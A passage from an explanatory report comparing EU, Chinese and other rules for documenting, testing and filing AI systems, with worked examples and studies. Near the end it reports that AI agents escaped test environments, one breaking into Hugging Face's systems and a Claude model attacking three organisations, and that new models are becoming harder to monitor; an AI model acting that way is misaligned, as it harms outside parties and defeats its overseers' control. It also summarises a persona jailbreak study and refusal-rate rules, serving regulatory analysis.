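| Who may use a simplified technical file | Small and medium-sized firms | Also "small mid-caps", the next size up |
| Who may simplify quality management | The smallest firms | Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked enterprises |
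| Public entry for a system claiming an exception | Included the grounds and the countries of sale | Includes neither |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Had to complement any data protection assessment | May copy or cross-refer to parts of it |

The legislators said they agreed to the delay because the standards, the guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the Act were all late. They judged that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. The new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards arrive, so the same problem could return in late 2027.

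The amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the separate law on machinery, to apply by August 2, 2028. And where one company develops both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the EU's AI Office now supervises most such systems in place of national authorities. (General-purpose models carry separate documentation duties of their own.)

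Another change makes it easier to look for bias. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity or health, which can prevent a company from checking how its tool treats a particular group. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The amended Act also allows deployers to do this, but doesn't require it, so the retailer could examine its own rankings if it chose to. It must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and it must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

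The rule for products already on sale may matter more than the delay. If the vendor lawfully sells one copy of its tool before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes that design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030, a deadline that applies to the council's use of the tool but not the retailer's.

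This gives vendors a reason to launch early. It may also discourage repairs. A vendor might learn in 2028 that its tool ranks people with career gaps too low. If the fix required a significant redesign, it would make the tool subject to all the duties, so the vendor could avoid them by leaving the flaw alone. The rule most benefits vendors that change their software least, but hiring software changes often, so many vendors will probably lose the exemption within a few years.

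### Machine-written files

No provider has yet had to produce a file under these rules, and companies rarely publish the documentation they have. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found so little real documentation that they had a language model write some for *AIReg-Bench*, which tests whether other models can judge compliance with the Act.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, to generate fictional high-risk systems for eight uses, including hiring. For each system, they used the model to generate a plan for whether and how the system would breach one of five articles, among them Article 9, and then a matching excerpt of technical documentation. They steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards violations.

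Six people with legal training, some of them still students, reviewed the results, with three reviewers for each excerpt. They rated how likely a large company would be to hand over such a document on a scale from 1 to 5, and the median rating was 4, a high probability. Short prompts had produced obvious, superficial violations, so the researchers refined the instructions until the text became more realistic.

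The reviewers also rated how likely each system was to comply with the relevant article, and ten language models did the same. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the reviewers' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.863. The weakest, OpenAI's o3 mini, scored 0.624 and was far too lenient, rating 54.2% of the excerpts above the human median and only 1.7% below it. Asking another model, GPT-4o, to be "harsh" and "critical" reduced its leniency but made it less accurate on the other measures.

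Agreement among the reviewers themselves was lower, at 0.651 on a related scale, partly because two of the six had strong and opposite leanings. Without those two, it rises to 0.786. The researchers also compared each model with the median of three opinions, which smooths out individual quirks. The difference in agreement therefore doesn't show that the model understands the Act better than lawyers do.

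The experiment's results are limited because each excerpt addressed a single article, while a real file covers all of them. The systems were also fictional, so the lawyers and models could judge only whether the text described a compliant system, not whether it was true. But all ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's models would probably do better at both writing and grading.

This makes it easy for a dishonest provider to fake a file. The invented vendor could skip its test and have a language model write up a plausible one, complete with a sample size, a flaw and a successful fix. A careful description used to be weak evidence of careful work because it took effort to write, and it is now even weaker evidence.

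The same technology lets regulators check files with less effort. An authority with ten inspectors could have a model read every file it obtains, list missing items and contradictions, and pick out the files a person should review. Honest vendors could use it to find omissions before a sale. Marino and colleagues describe several tools in development, including one that helps people bring their drafts into line with Article 11 and another that predicts a system's compliance from its existing project documents.

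Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a good result from an automated assessor. A vendor that can run the regulator's checker, or a similar one, can keep rewriting the file until it passes. If each draft has a 20% chance of passing, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance that at least one will pass, without any change to the vendor's tool. Automated checking works against carelessness and honest omissions. To detect fabrication, an inspector needs evidence from outside the file, such as the logs, the test data, or the results of running the tool on applications the inspector chooses.

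### Too heavy, too trusting or too vague

Businesses object mainly to the cost. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that a compliance assessment takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500 per system, and that assessments can account for up to 17% of an AI project's total cost. These estimates date from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. The burden also varies widely between firms, since €7,500 is 17% of a €44,000 project but less than 1% of a €1 million one. This is why small companies complain the most.

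The 2026 amendment simplifies the forms, and language models should make the writing cheaper still, but neither makes testing much cheaper. If recruiters spend three minutes on each of the vendor's 1,000 old applications, the test takes 50 hours of their time. The test, rather than the writing, uncovered the problem with career gaps, so a reform that shortens the file would lose little if it kept the test. Letting a small vendor describe its testing in one sentence might save money by removing the vendor's reason to test.

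Other critics think the Act trusts providers too much. The vendor decides whether its tool is exempt, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and whether its own file proves compliance, and it has a financial interest in each answer. Defenders can point to the fines, the public register and the authorities' powers to obtain data, all stronger than anything in New York's law. Sending every listed system to a notified body would also require many more qualified assessors. The Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Authorities can gather evidence on how well internal control works only if they inspect some files that look good, and the Commission will need that evidence.

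There is also a case for making the duties clearer instead of fewer, since cutting a heading from Annex IV would still leave the vendor unsure whether 67% is enough. The amending regulation supports this, as its recitals attribute a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to delays in standards and institutions. The article *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also sees a need for further guidance.

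In the AIReg-Bench experiment, three reviewers read the same excerpt about a credit-scoring system and the same text of Article 9. One gave the lowest possible score for compliance and the other two gave the highest. Marino and colleagues think the lack of established guidance and court rulings may partly explain such disagreements. A provider facing that much uncertainty can spend more than necessary on compliance, or it can look for an adviser who will judge its system compliant.

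A standard with a fixed pass mark is clear, but companies may work towards the number, as the lender did with its tiny loans to women. A standard could avoid some of this by specifying the test and letting the provider set the pass mark. For instance, it could set a minimum sample for each group and require the provider to lodge its threshold with the authority before testing. The vendor could then no longer choose its threshold after seeing that the tool had found 8 of the 12.

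## China: security assessment and filing before a chatbot is released

Before a company offers a chatbot or other generative AI service to the public, it must file an assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and officials also test the model themselves. China's national standard for these services requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets each provider choose its own threshold for acceptable risk.

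### Two kinds of filing

The older duty is the algorithm registry, which began in March 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms. It covers services such as short-video feeds, search rankings and shopping recommendations, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview for the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026). Rules on synthetic text, voices and images extended the registry in January 2023. Only services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities" have to file, which roughly means services that could shape what many people think or move them to act together.

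A provider of algorithmic recommendations files within ten working days after launch, submitting its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it intends to publish. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, concludes from interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024 that this filing is largely a formality.

Article 17 of the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires a security assessment and a filing under the 2022 rules, but in practice officials built a separate and much harder process. A company has to complete this process, the large-model filing, before launch. It submits a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, its data-labelling rules, its blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives provincial officials accounts to try the unreleased model. The provincial office passes the filing up to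 the national regulator, according to the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies. A company that only calls someone else's filed model needs a simpler registration with its local office.

No company formally fails. If officials are not satisfied, they withhold acceptance, and the company adjusts its model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds. Angela Huyue Zhang has written that many firms merely register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan argues that regulators run the process more like a licensing regime. The interviews support Sheehan, because they show that officials can keep a model offline. The difference matters legally, at least in the view of 王 (2023), whose article on administrative filings in general, *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, argues that a filing exists to give the state information and does not prohibit anyone from acting. The article counts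 filings that work as licences among the abuses.

### What the standard requires

The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It followed TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the earlier document as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, which have to pass the test themselves, were among the organisations that drafted the standard. The standard is formally a recommendation, but its introduction lists filing among the tasks it supports.

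Each company writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group of risks | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 each, 400 in all |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 each, 450 in all |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copying protected works, revealing trade secrets | 20 each, 100 in all |
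| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 each, 140 in all |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information | 20 each, 40 in all |

These minimums add up to 1,130, and the company can put the other 870 questions wherever it likes.

Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website, the company samples the content and must not collect from that source if more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content with any risk from the first four groups. After collection, the company samples the data again, applies the same limit, and filters whatever it keeps. An assessor then tests the filtered data and the finished model.

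| What the assessor tests | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | At least 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank | At least 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | Refuses at least 95% |
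| Questions the model should answer | At least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90% rule and the 5% limit on sources are in the main text. The other pass marks are in an appendix marked "for reference". On refusals, the main text requires only that a model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal content, and answer all others.

Without a limit on refusals, a chatbot could score 100% on the main test by refusing every question, because a refusal contains none of the 31 risks. The bank of questions that a model should answer therefore has to cover subjects that a cautious developer might block altogether, such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

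### A model that fails and then passes

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. Human reviewers accept 931 of 1,000 answers, and software accepts 942. The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96%. But it fails because it also refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 8%.

The engineers train the chatbot to answer more questions. It then refuses only 10 harmless questions, but it refuses 282 forbidden ones, three short of the 285 it needs. After another round of training, it refuses 13 harmless questions and 287 forbidden ones. Its other scores are still high enough, so it passes.

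The company writes the main bank itself, so the bank isn't a random sample of the sensitive questions users will ask. If it were, a score of 931 out of 1,000 would put the true rate of acceptable answers between about 91% and 95%. The standard also suggests that companies build a bank of risky questions, use it to optimise the model, and then test again, but it doesn't require them to keep the questions used for training out of the final test. Suppose the chatbot originally handled 80% of unfamiliar sensitive questions acceptably. Training on the bank might raise its score on the bank to 93% but its score on unfamiliar questions only to 82%. The filing would contain only the 93%, which is another example of Goodhart's law. The company must update the bank every month, which helps if the new questions are really different, but the standard doesn't specify how many must change.

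An average can also hide a complete failure on one subject. Suppose the bank has the minimum 140 questions on other people's rights, and the chatbot gives harmful answers to all of them. If it handles the other 1,860 questions perfectly, it still scores 93%.

The final standard's output test also doesn't require anyone to try to trick the model into a forbidden answer, though companies must separately monitor what users type for attacks. Bit Wise noted the same omission in the May 2024 draft in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) told models to adopt a dangerous persona and forbade them to refuse. The average share of answers that complied with the regulations fell from 92.8% to 76.0%. It fell from 97.0% to 90.6% for Chinese models and from 88.6% to 61.4% for the others.

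### The regulator's own test

Officials do not publish the questions they ask a model. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that many of them concerned political sensitivities and President Xi Jinping (passages reproduced in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*). An employee of a company in Hangzhou said a special team came to the office and carried out the audit in a conference room. The company failed at first for reasons that were unclear to it, and asked its peers for advice. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said. The company passed on its second attempt, after months.

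Companies also seem to prepare for more than the written minimum. Bit Wise reports that NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, recommends 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%, because provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard. NetEase profits if customers think the process is hard, but *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (Axios, 2024) reports larger numbers from the Wall Street Journal's sources, who described banks of 20,000 to 70,000 questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model will decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

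Secret questions partly fix the weakness of a test that the company writes for itself. The company can't train its chatbot on questions it has never seen, though it learns something about them from each failed attempt. Keeping the reasons for failing secret is harder to defend, because officials could tell a company that its chatbot had refused too many history questions, for example, without revealing any of the questions.

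Waiting for approval can hurt a company more than paying for the paperwork. For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a writer posed as a student start-up and asked online sellers to help with a filing. The sellers quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000). Review typically takes two to five months, and a company that has to start again may wait up to a year. One seller offered to write all the documents in 15 working days while the customer worked on the model. Someone who never worked on the system may then write the risk assessment, in which case the developers learn little from it. In many places, companies also need a successful filing to get local subsidies, which gives them another reason to want the filing itself.

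Some of the documents may be false. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argues that companies can train on forbidden data and conceal it. Officials who try the chatbot can see its answers but not its training data.

### How many services have filed

By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing process, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total a year later at 748. By October 31, 2026, it had reached 1,245, with another 955 applications registered locally because they run on a filed model, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). ChinaTalk's figure of more than 6,000 filings appears to include the older algorithm registry.

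These totals include only successes. The regulator doesn't publish how many companies are still waiting or have given up, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate.

Outsiders can check whether an individual service has complied more easily in China than in New York, where a missing audit may mean that the law doesn't apply. A Chinese service must display the name of its model and its filing or registration number. If a popular public chatbot shows no number, users have good reason to be suspicious, although the phrase "public opinion properties" leaves some room for argument about whether the rules cover less obvious products.

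Unfiled services also risk being removed from app stores. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that in July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI rules took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services because they lacked permits the store said they needed. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that by July 2026 the first phase of a government campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products. That figure covers more than missing filings, but it suggests that many products reach the public without following the rules.

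### Whether companies meet the standard

A company that can't launch until officials are satisfied has a strong reason to change its model, unlike New York employers, whose audits have no pass mark.

The test scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Cui and colleagues put 2,303 questions to 20 models. Most of the questions came from a public test suite by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which both helped draft the standard. Chinese models did better on average in all six categories, with the largest gaps on the constitution and socialist core values. But Claude 4.5 scored 98.3% overall and GPT-5.1 scored 95.7%, compared with 98.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3. China blocks Western chatbots, so neither American model needed to pass a filing. Some models also did well mainly by refusing borderline questions.

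Any company can train its model on a public test suite. Comparing the model's scores on the suite with its scores on new questions of the same kind would show how much such training affects scores. The 203 questions that Cui and colleagues wrote themselves can't be used for this comparison, because they all concern the constitution.

There is better evidence that political control extends beyond the companies' own questions. The critical report *Controlling information in the age of AI* put its own questions to three Chinese chatbots in simplified Chinese and found that all three strictly followed official narratives. The filing may not be the only cause, since after launch companies must also filter users' inputs and the chatbot's replies.

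### Safety or political content

A company can fully meet the standard without making its model safe in a broader sense. About three quarters of the minimum required questions concern socialist core values or discrimination, and the blocked keywords and forbidden questions have to cover only those two categories. CSET's note on the 2024 draft, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求(征求意见稿)* (2024), concludes that the draft addresses some cybersecurity concerns but focuses primarily on content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

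The list emphasises political risks, but its "socialist core values" category also covers terrorism and pornography, and many governments would recognise the listed risks to privacy, health and reputation. A single score combines all these risks, so a reader can't tell whether a model lost points for helping a stalker or for discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

Chinese officials present the system as a way to support the industry as well as control it. In its latest notice, the regulator says filing promotes both innovation and orderly use, and its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised in August 2024 to improve the process and reduce companies' costs. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some officials are wary of regulating too much.

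Chinese scholars mostly criticise the procedure. The law article *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* finds that filing gives the state information and encourages companies to govern themselves, but that the review rules are incomplete. It proposes that officials tell applicants what to correct, sort filings by type for review, and inspect companies at random. The first proposal would have helped the company in Hangzhou. 刘 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, finds that the older registry has unclear requirements and lacks a proper system for public disclosure.

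Outside critics are more concerned about what the standard omits. TC260-003 told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware or biological and chemical weapons. The 2024 draft dropped that passage, and the final list of 31 risks doesn't mention these dangers by name. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* reports that the project's staff could still get dangerous instructions from leading Chinese models.

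Regulators could add weapons questions to the same bank and keep the same procedure, but they would have to change the pass mark. A 90% average may be tolerable when the failures are rude or inaccurate answers, but it would let a model give usable weapons instructions one time in ten.

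## The EU AI Act: documentation and risk reports for general-purpose models

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, cover dangers that China's chatbot standard does not name, such as help with biological weapons. Developers of the most capable models must explain in writing to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The rules set no pass mark, and no official has to approve a model before its release.

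Other companies build products on these models. The invented hiring vendor, for example, might replace its own ranking software with a language model rented from a large developer. It would then need to know how that model behaves to complete its technical file. The duties on model developers have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

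### Two sets of duties

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the data it used for training.

Providers of free, open-source models need only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including with tests designed to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from attackers.

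A common rule of thumb is that training computation equals six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so its provider normally has only the Article 53 duties. With 200 billion parameters and the same data, training takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and Article 55 applies as well.

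Outsiders often can't do this calculation, because many developers publish neither number. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. With such a list, the public would not have to guess which models are covered, as it has to guess about coverage under New York's hiring law.

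### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act gives little detail on what these duties involve. CSET notes that it is unclear what providers must do in practice to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". Independent experts appointed by the Commission filled in the details in a voluntary code with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety.

The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces the part on documentation. It includes a form covering the model's design, permitted uses, training method and data, and the computation and energy used in training. The form specifies whether each entry is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. The provider keeps old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release. The AI Office sees the form only if it asks, and it must state its legal basis and request only what it strictly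 needs.

The hiring vendor receives the entries meant for companies like it. It can also request further information it needs to understand the model's limits or meet its own legal duties, and the developer normally has 14 days to reply. But the chapter doesn't require the developer to run new tests, so if the developer never checked how the model treats applicants with career gaps, the vendor will have to find out for itself.

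The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires developers to write a framework describing how they manage risk in general, and a model report applying that framework to a particular model.

In the framework, the developer divides risks into tiers, describes the safeguards each tier would require, and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation. It also assigns responsibilities in the framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles the developer must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership,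 support and monitoring, and assurance.

Suppose a developer decides that a model reaches its second tier for cyberattacks if it can break into a simulated company network in at least 20% of attempts. A new model succeeds in three of 20 attempts, or 15%, but with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The Code therefore requires a safety margin, which the developer chooses along with the tier. With a margin of ten percentage points, the developer would act at 10% and the model would need the stronger safeguards, while with a margin of four points, it would act at 16% and the model would not need them.

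The deadlines make it harder for a developer to choose its risk tiers after seeing the test results. The developer must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before launch. If it notifies on June 1 and plans to launch on September 1, the framework has to be ready by June 29, perhaps before the final tests. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The developer can still revise its tiers in August, but it must record what it changed and why, so an alert official could spot a change made to suit the results.

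### The model report

A signatory must submit the model report before it puts the model on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report. The full report describes the tests, the safeguards and any independent evaluations. It must also specify how the signatory intends the model to operate. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* compares this specification to documents that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish.

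Most importantly, the developer has to argue that the remaining risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which its argument would fail. For instance, it might argue that a model capable of serious cyberattacks is acceptable because a filter blocks nearly all requests for help with such attacks. If someone published a reliable way around the filter, the argument would no longer hold, and the developer would have to update the report.

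The AI Office can read the report, but the developer doesn't need its approval and may release the model on the day it submits the report. Officials must keep the contents confidential. The public gets at most a summary, which the developer publishes only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer may remove sensitive material from this summary.

### Who signed, and what they gained

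The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No Chinese company is on the list. Meta refused to sign. According to TechInformed, it said the Code was too restrictive and set Europe "down the wrong path". The Act applies to any of these companies that offer their models in the EU, whether or not they signed.

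Articles 53 and 55 allow providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but they reserve the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. The legal texts therefore don't support CSET's description of the reward for signing the Code as a "presumption of conformity". The Code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could accept that a signatory had carried out every measure and still find a breach.

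Signing still has practical advantages. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that companies outside the Code lack legal certainty. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when setting fines. A company that doesn't sign has to design its own way of showing compliance and persuade the AI Office that it is adequate.

### How much detail a training-data summary needs

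The training data summary is the only document that every provider must publish. Article 53 requires it to be "sufficiently detailed" and to follow a template from the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The summary is partly meant to help copyright holders exercise their rights, according to the Commission's announcement in *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

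California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets.

| Subject | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | Names the top 10% of scraped domains, by amount of content | Gives the sources or owners of the datasets, in summary |
| Licensed data | Whether the provider has licences from rights holders, and for what kind of content | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
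| Amount of data | A broad band for each type of data | The number of data points, in general ranges |
| Copyright | What the provider does to respect opt-outs | Whether the data include protected material |
| People's data | Whether it trained on its users' data, and from which services | Whether the data include personal information |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself |

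If a developer collected text from five million websites, the EU template would require it to name 500,000 of them. A national newspaper would probably be listed, and could then check whether the developer had ignored its request not to be scraped, but a photographer with a small portfolio site probably wouldn't be. Under the Californian law, both might learn only that the developer used publicly available web pages.

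Some questions under both laws are too coarse to be useful. The EU's middle size band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one dataset in that band can be 10,000 times as large as another. California's law requires developers to say whether their data include copyrighted material, and the answer is yes for any model trained on ordinary web pages.

Companies' disclosures only partly reflect these differences. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages for California describe their training data sources by category, such as public web pages, data from other companies and data from users, without listing the websites. In the EU, open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published detailed summaries by January 2026, but Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that disclosures from leading companies remained vague. According to the Future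 of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, so a missing summary isn't always a violation.

Developers object that detailed summaries would give away trade secrets, as xAI has argued in a lawsuit against AB 2013. This argument has some force for unusual datasets that a company found or paid for, since a competitor could copy the selection, but less for a list of popular websites that every large developer probably scrapes. Developers also have reason to prefer vague summaries because a newspaper that finds its name on a list may sue.

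### What providers write about the Act

Many smaller providers keep their documentation on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected the public repositories created there up to September 2, 2026, a month after fines became possible. They searched the repositories for references to the Act, and two people classified every match. Many matches were false, mostly because the search term "AIA" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

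That left 1,394 repository cards, the pages where owners describe their uploads. Of these, 1,012 described models, 211 datasets and 171 applications. Together they made up 0.033% of the roughly 4.2 million cards on the platform.

In 1,128 of the 1,394 cards, the reference was a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners asserted that their model complied, while others told users in the EU that compliance was up to them. The statements mostly addressed who was responsible, with little about how anyone had complied. One owner argued that a model was not general-purpose because its training took fewer than 10²³ operations. The owner attributed this threshold to the Act, but it comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

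The 0.033% is not a compliance rate, because many of the uploads are probably not general-purpose models and an owner can publish everything Article 53 requires without naming the Act. The researchers make the same point and add that one organisation may have pasted the same sentence into many cards. They also searched only public pages in English. The finding about content is more informative, because an owner who had done the work could easily have linked to it.

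The public hasn't made up for this by checking the cards. Of 41 discussions on the platform that mentioned the Act, 15 alleged a violation. But one user started ten of those 15, and other people reported that user for spam in three of them.

Large developers' public disclosure is not much better. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 pass-or-fail indicators. They used reports from the companies where they could get them and otherwise gathered public information themselves. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computation, and the use and effects of their models.

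Some of that fall comes from changes to the index, which added indicators and assessed companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The results also date from December 2025, when the EU's duties had applied for only four months and nobody could yet fine a company for ignoring them. They are therefore better evidence of how little companies disclose when disclosure is mostly voluntary than of how well Article 53 works.

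### What the AI Office can see

The regulator may know more about a model than its developer publishes. The Code only encourages signatories to publish their model documentation, but the AI Office can demand it and receives safety frameworks and model reports without redactions. A developer can tell officials exactly which safeguard failed in a test of biological weapons risk, which would be reckless to post online. Neither the Hugging Face study nor the transparency index would cover these confidential disclosures. Rights holders still need public disclosure, because a newspaper can't use a list of websites that only the AI Office has read.

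The argument also depends on whether officials can tell a good report from a bad one. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three organisations argue that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computation and test results.

The AI Office has 145 staff, including 38 on its safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Code's drafters expected the safety chapter to cover between five and 15 companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. That would mean between two and eight safety staff per company. They could read the reports closely, but repeating the main tests would take much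 more work. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

For the first year, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, meetings in which it clarified questions and pressed providers to improve. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says these are still its first choice. If they are not enough, it can formally request information or access to a model, require safeguards, impose fines, or order a provider to withdraw a model from the market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says it can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code.

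The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after these powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and training methods (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models, and these may give it evidence that a developer left out.

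### The first test case

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October, the AI Office sent both companies requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. This is some evidence against the hope that regulators learn things the public doesn't, though an incident account is not the same as a model report.

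The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. Uuk writes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not yet announced a fine for any model provider under the Act.

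Legal experts doubt that the Act could be used against either company, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Code gives the Commission some support, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act. If the exemption covers these tests, the two companies may have promised assessments that the law doesn't yet require, and the Commission could not fine them merely for breaking that promise.

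## California's SB 53: developers must publish and follow their own safety framework

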